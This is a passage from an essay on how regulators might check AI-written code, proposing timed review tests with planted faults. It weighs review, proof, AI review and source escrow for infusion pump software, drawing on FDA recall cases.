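The usual approach is to set style rules, such as a maximum length for functions. These rules are easy to check and specify in advance how an AI should write. But a program can follow them all and still be confusing. The software company Qt notes that decades of research have not conclusively shown that most code-quality measures reliably predict how hard code is to maintain.

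A better requirement would measure whether people understand the code. Independent reviewers would have a fixed amount of time to predict what the program does in particular situations and to look for faults that a laboratory had planted. In timed experiments by Kirchner and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, people made more mistakes when a model's work was harder to follow, which suggests that such a test could work.

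A laboratory might choose 40 excerpts from a program, plant a fault in half of them and leave the rest unchanged. It would record how many faults reviewers found, how many false alarms they raised and how many of their predictions were right. Without the unchanged excerpts, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

Such a small test would be imprecise. If reviewers found 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from 68% to 99%, assuming the faults are independent. If they found 90 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 82% and 95%. Twenty faults are enough to identify very confusing code, but not to show that code meets a demanding standard.

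The pass mark is also hard to choose. No developer in the study by Edmundson and colleagues found every vulnerability, so a rule requiring reviewers to find them all would fail nearly all code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Regulators could instead give the same reviewers code from a similar product with a good safety record, and require the new code to be at least as easy to check. The comparison would account for differences between groups of reviewers.

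The laboratory should run the test once without AI help and once with the tools that reviewers normally use. If reviewers can follow the code only with AI, the owner will depend on that AI whenever something goes wrong. The laboratory also has to choose the excerpts itself and keep its planted faults secret, or makers will train their models to do well on the test.

This test would take far more work than an automatic style check. If five reviewers spent half an hour on each of 40 excerpts, the reviewing alone would take 100 hours. A sensible regulator would use style rules for every change and reserve the full test for new products and major revisions. Even high scores would not show that reviewers could find a skilfully hidden backdoor.

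### An infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a rate set by a nurse or another trained person. Its software controls the motor and sounds an alarm if something goes wrong, and the FDA says it may contain more than 100,000 lines of code. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) counted about 56,000 reports of adverse events and 87 recalls from 2005 to 2009. The faults described below are not known to involve AI-written code, but an AI could make the same programming mistakes.

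Some regulatory consultants think the FDA could never clear a device whose AI-written code no person has read, according to Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared*. Innolitics, which is also a consultancy, nevertheless offers a guide to doing it. The four approaches would place quite different demands on those involved:

| Approach | Maker | Hospital | Regulator |
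|---|---|---|---|
| Source that people can read | Writes code that outside reviewers can follow, and pays for their review of each update | Buys only pumps that have passed | Sets the pass mark and approves the reviewers |
| Proof and testing | Proves the main safety properties and tests the finished pump | Says how staff really use the pump | Approves the specification and its assumptions |
| AI review | Uses reviewers from several developers and keeps their full records | Reports faults that the reviewers missed | Plants faults to measure detection and false alarms |
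| Controlled access or escrow | Deposits the source for every version | Checks which version each pump runs, and agrees when it can have the source examined | Inspects the deposit and confirms that it matches the shipped binary |

At 200 lines an hour, one person could read 100,000 lines of source code in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. That is a modest amount of work for a product that its maker may sell to many hospitals.

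Proof would work best against faults that people can describe precisely. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) concerns a pump that might start delivery without warning that the dose was outside a recommended limit. A specification could easily require that warning, and software with this fault could not be proved to meet it. Makers could start from the reference specifications that an FDA research project has published for one type of pump.

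A proof could also cover strange inputs that reviewers and testers might not think of. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, the Ivenix pump could freeze if someone entered a rate above the drug's limit with two leading zeros, such as 0010. The same software could also miscalculate the remaining battery power. The maker, Fresenius Kabi, had reported two serious injuries associated with these problems.

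Version 5.10.2 corrected both faults but introduced another. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* explains that the new software could misreport the battery's health and then shut down the pump unless someone plugged it in. Human reviewers, AI reviewers or a proof might have caught this, but only if the maker had used them again for the update.

A proof would miss faults that lie outside its assumptions. In an older case, a fault called "key bounce" made a pump occasionally register one key press as several, so a rate entered as 10 could become 100. If the specification assumed that each press produced exactly one signal, a correct proof would not reveal the problem, but an experienced engineer who read the code might notice it.

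Reading the source code or proving it correct would not catch a mistake in installation. In 2025 the FDA announced that Baxter might have put software for version 8 of its Spectrum pump on some version 6 pumps, and it later gave employee error as the cause. This mistake could have happened even if the source code for both versions was perfect. Controlled access would help if the escrow holder published a digital fingerprint of each approved binary and hospitals compared it with the software on their pumps. Hospitals would also have to check that the software version was right for the pump model.

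If someone at the maker planted a hidden function, human and AI reviewers might both miss it. A complete specification of when the pump may change its rate or stop would offer better protection, if the hospital or regulator had approved it. Escrow would not prevent the first injury unless someone inspected the deposit beforehand, but it would let investigators look for the cause without the maker's cooperation.

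Some failures have little to do with code. A separate *Infusion Pump Correction* from the FDA says that dropping an Ivenix pump could loosen a cable, causing the touchscreen to register random touches or stop responding. *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) describes tubing that made another pump less accurate than its maker had stated, especially at very low rates. A reviewer could understand every line of the software and miss both problems. BD, which makes the tubing, found the inaccuracy by continuing to test its products.
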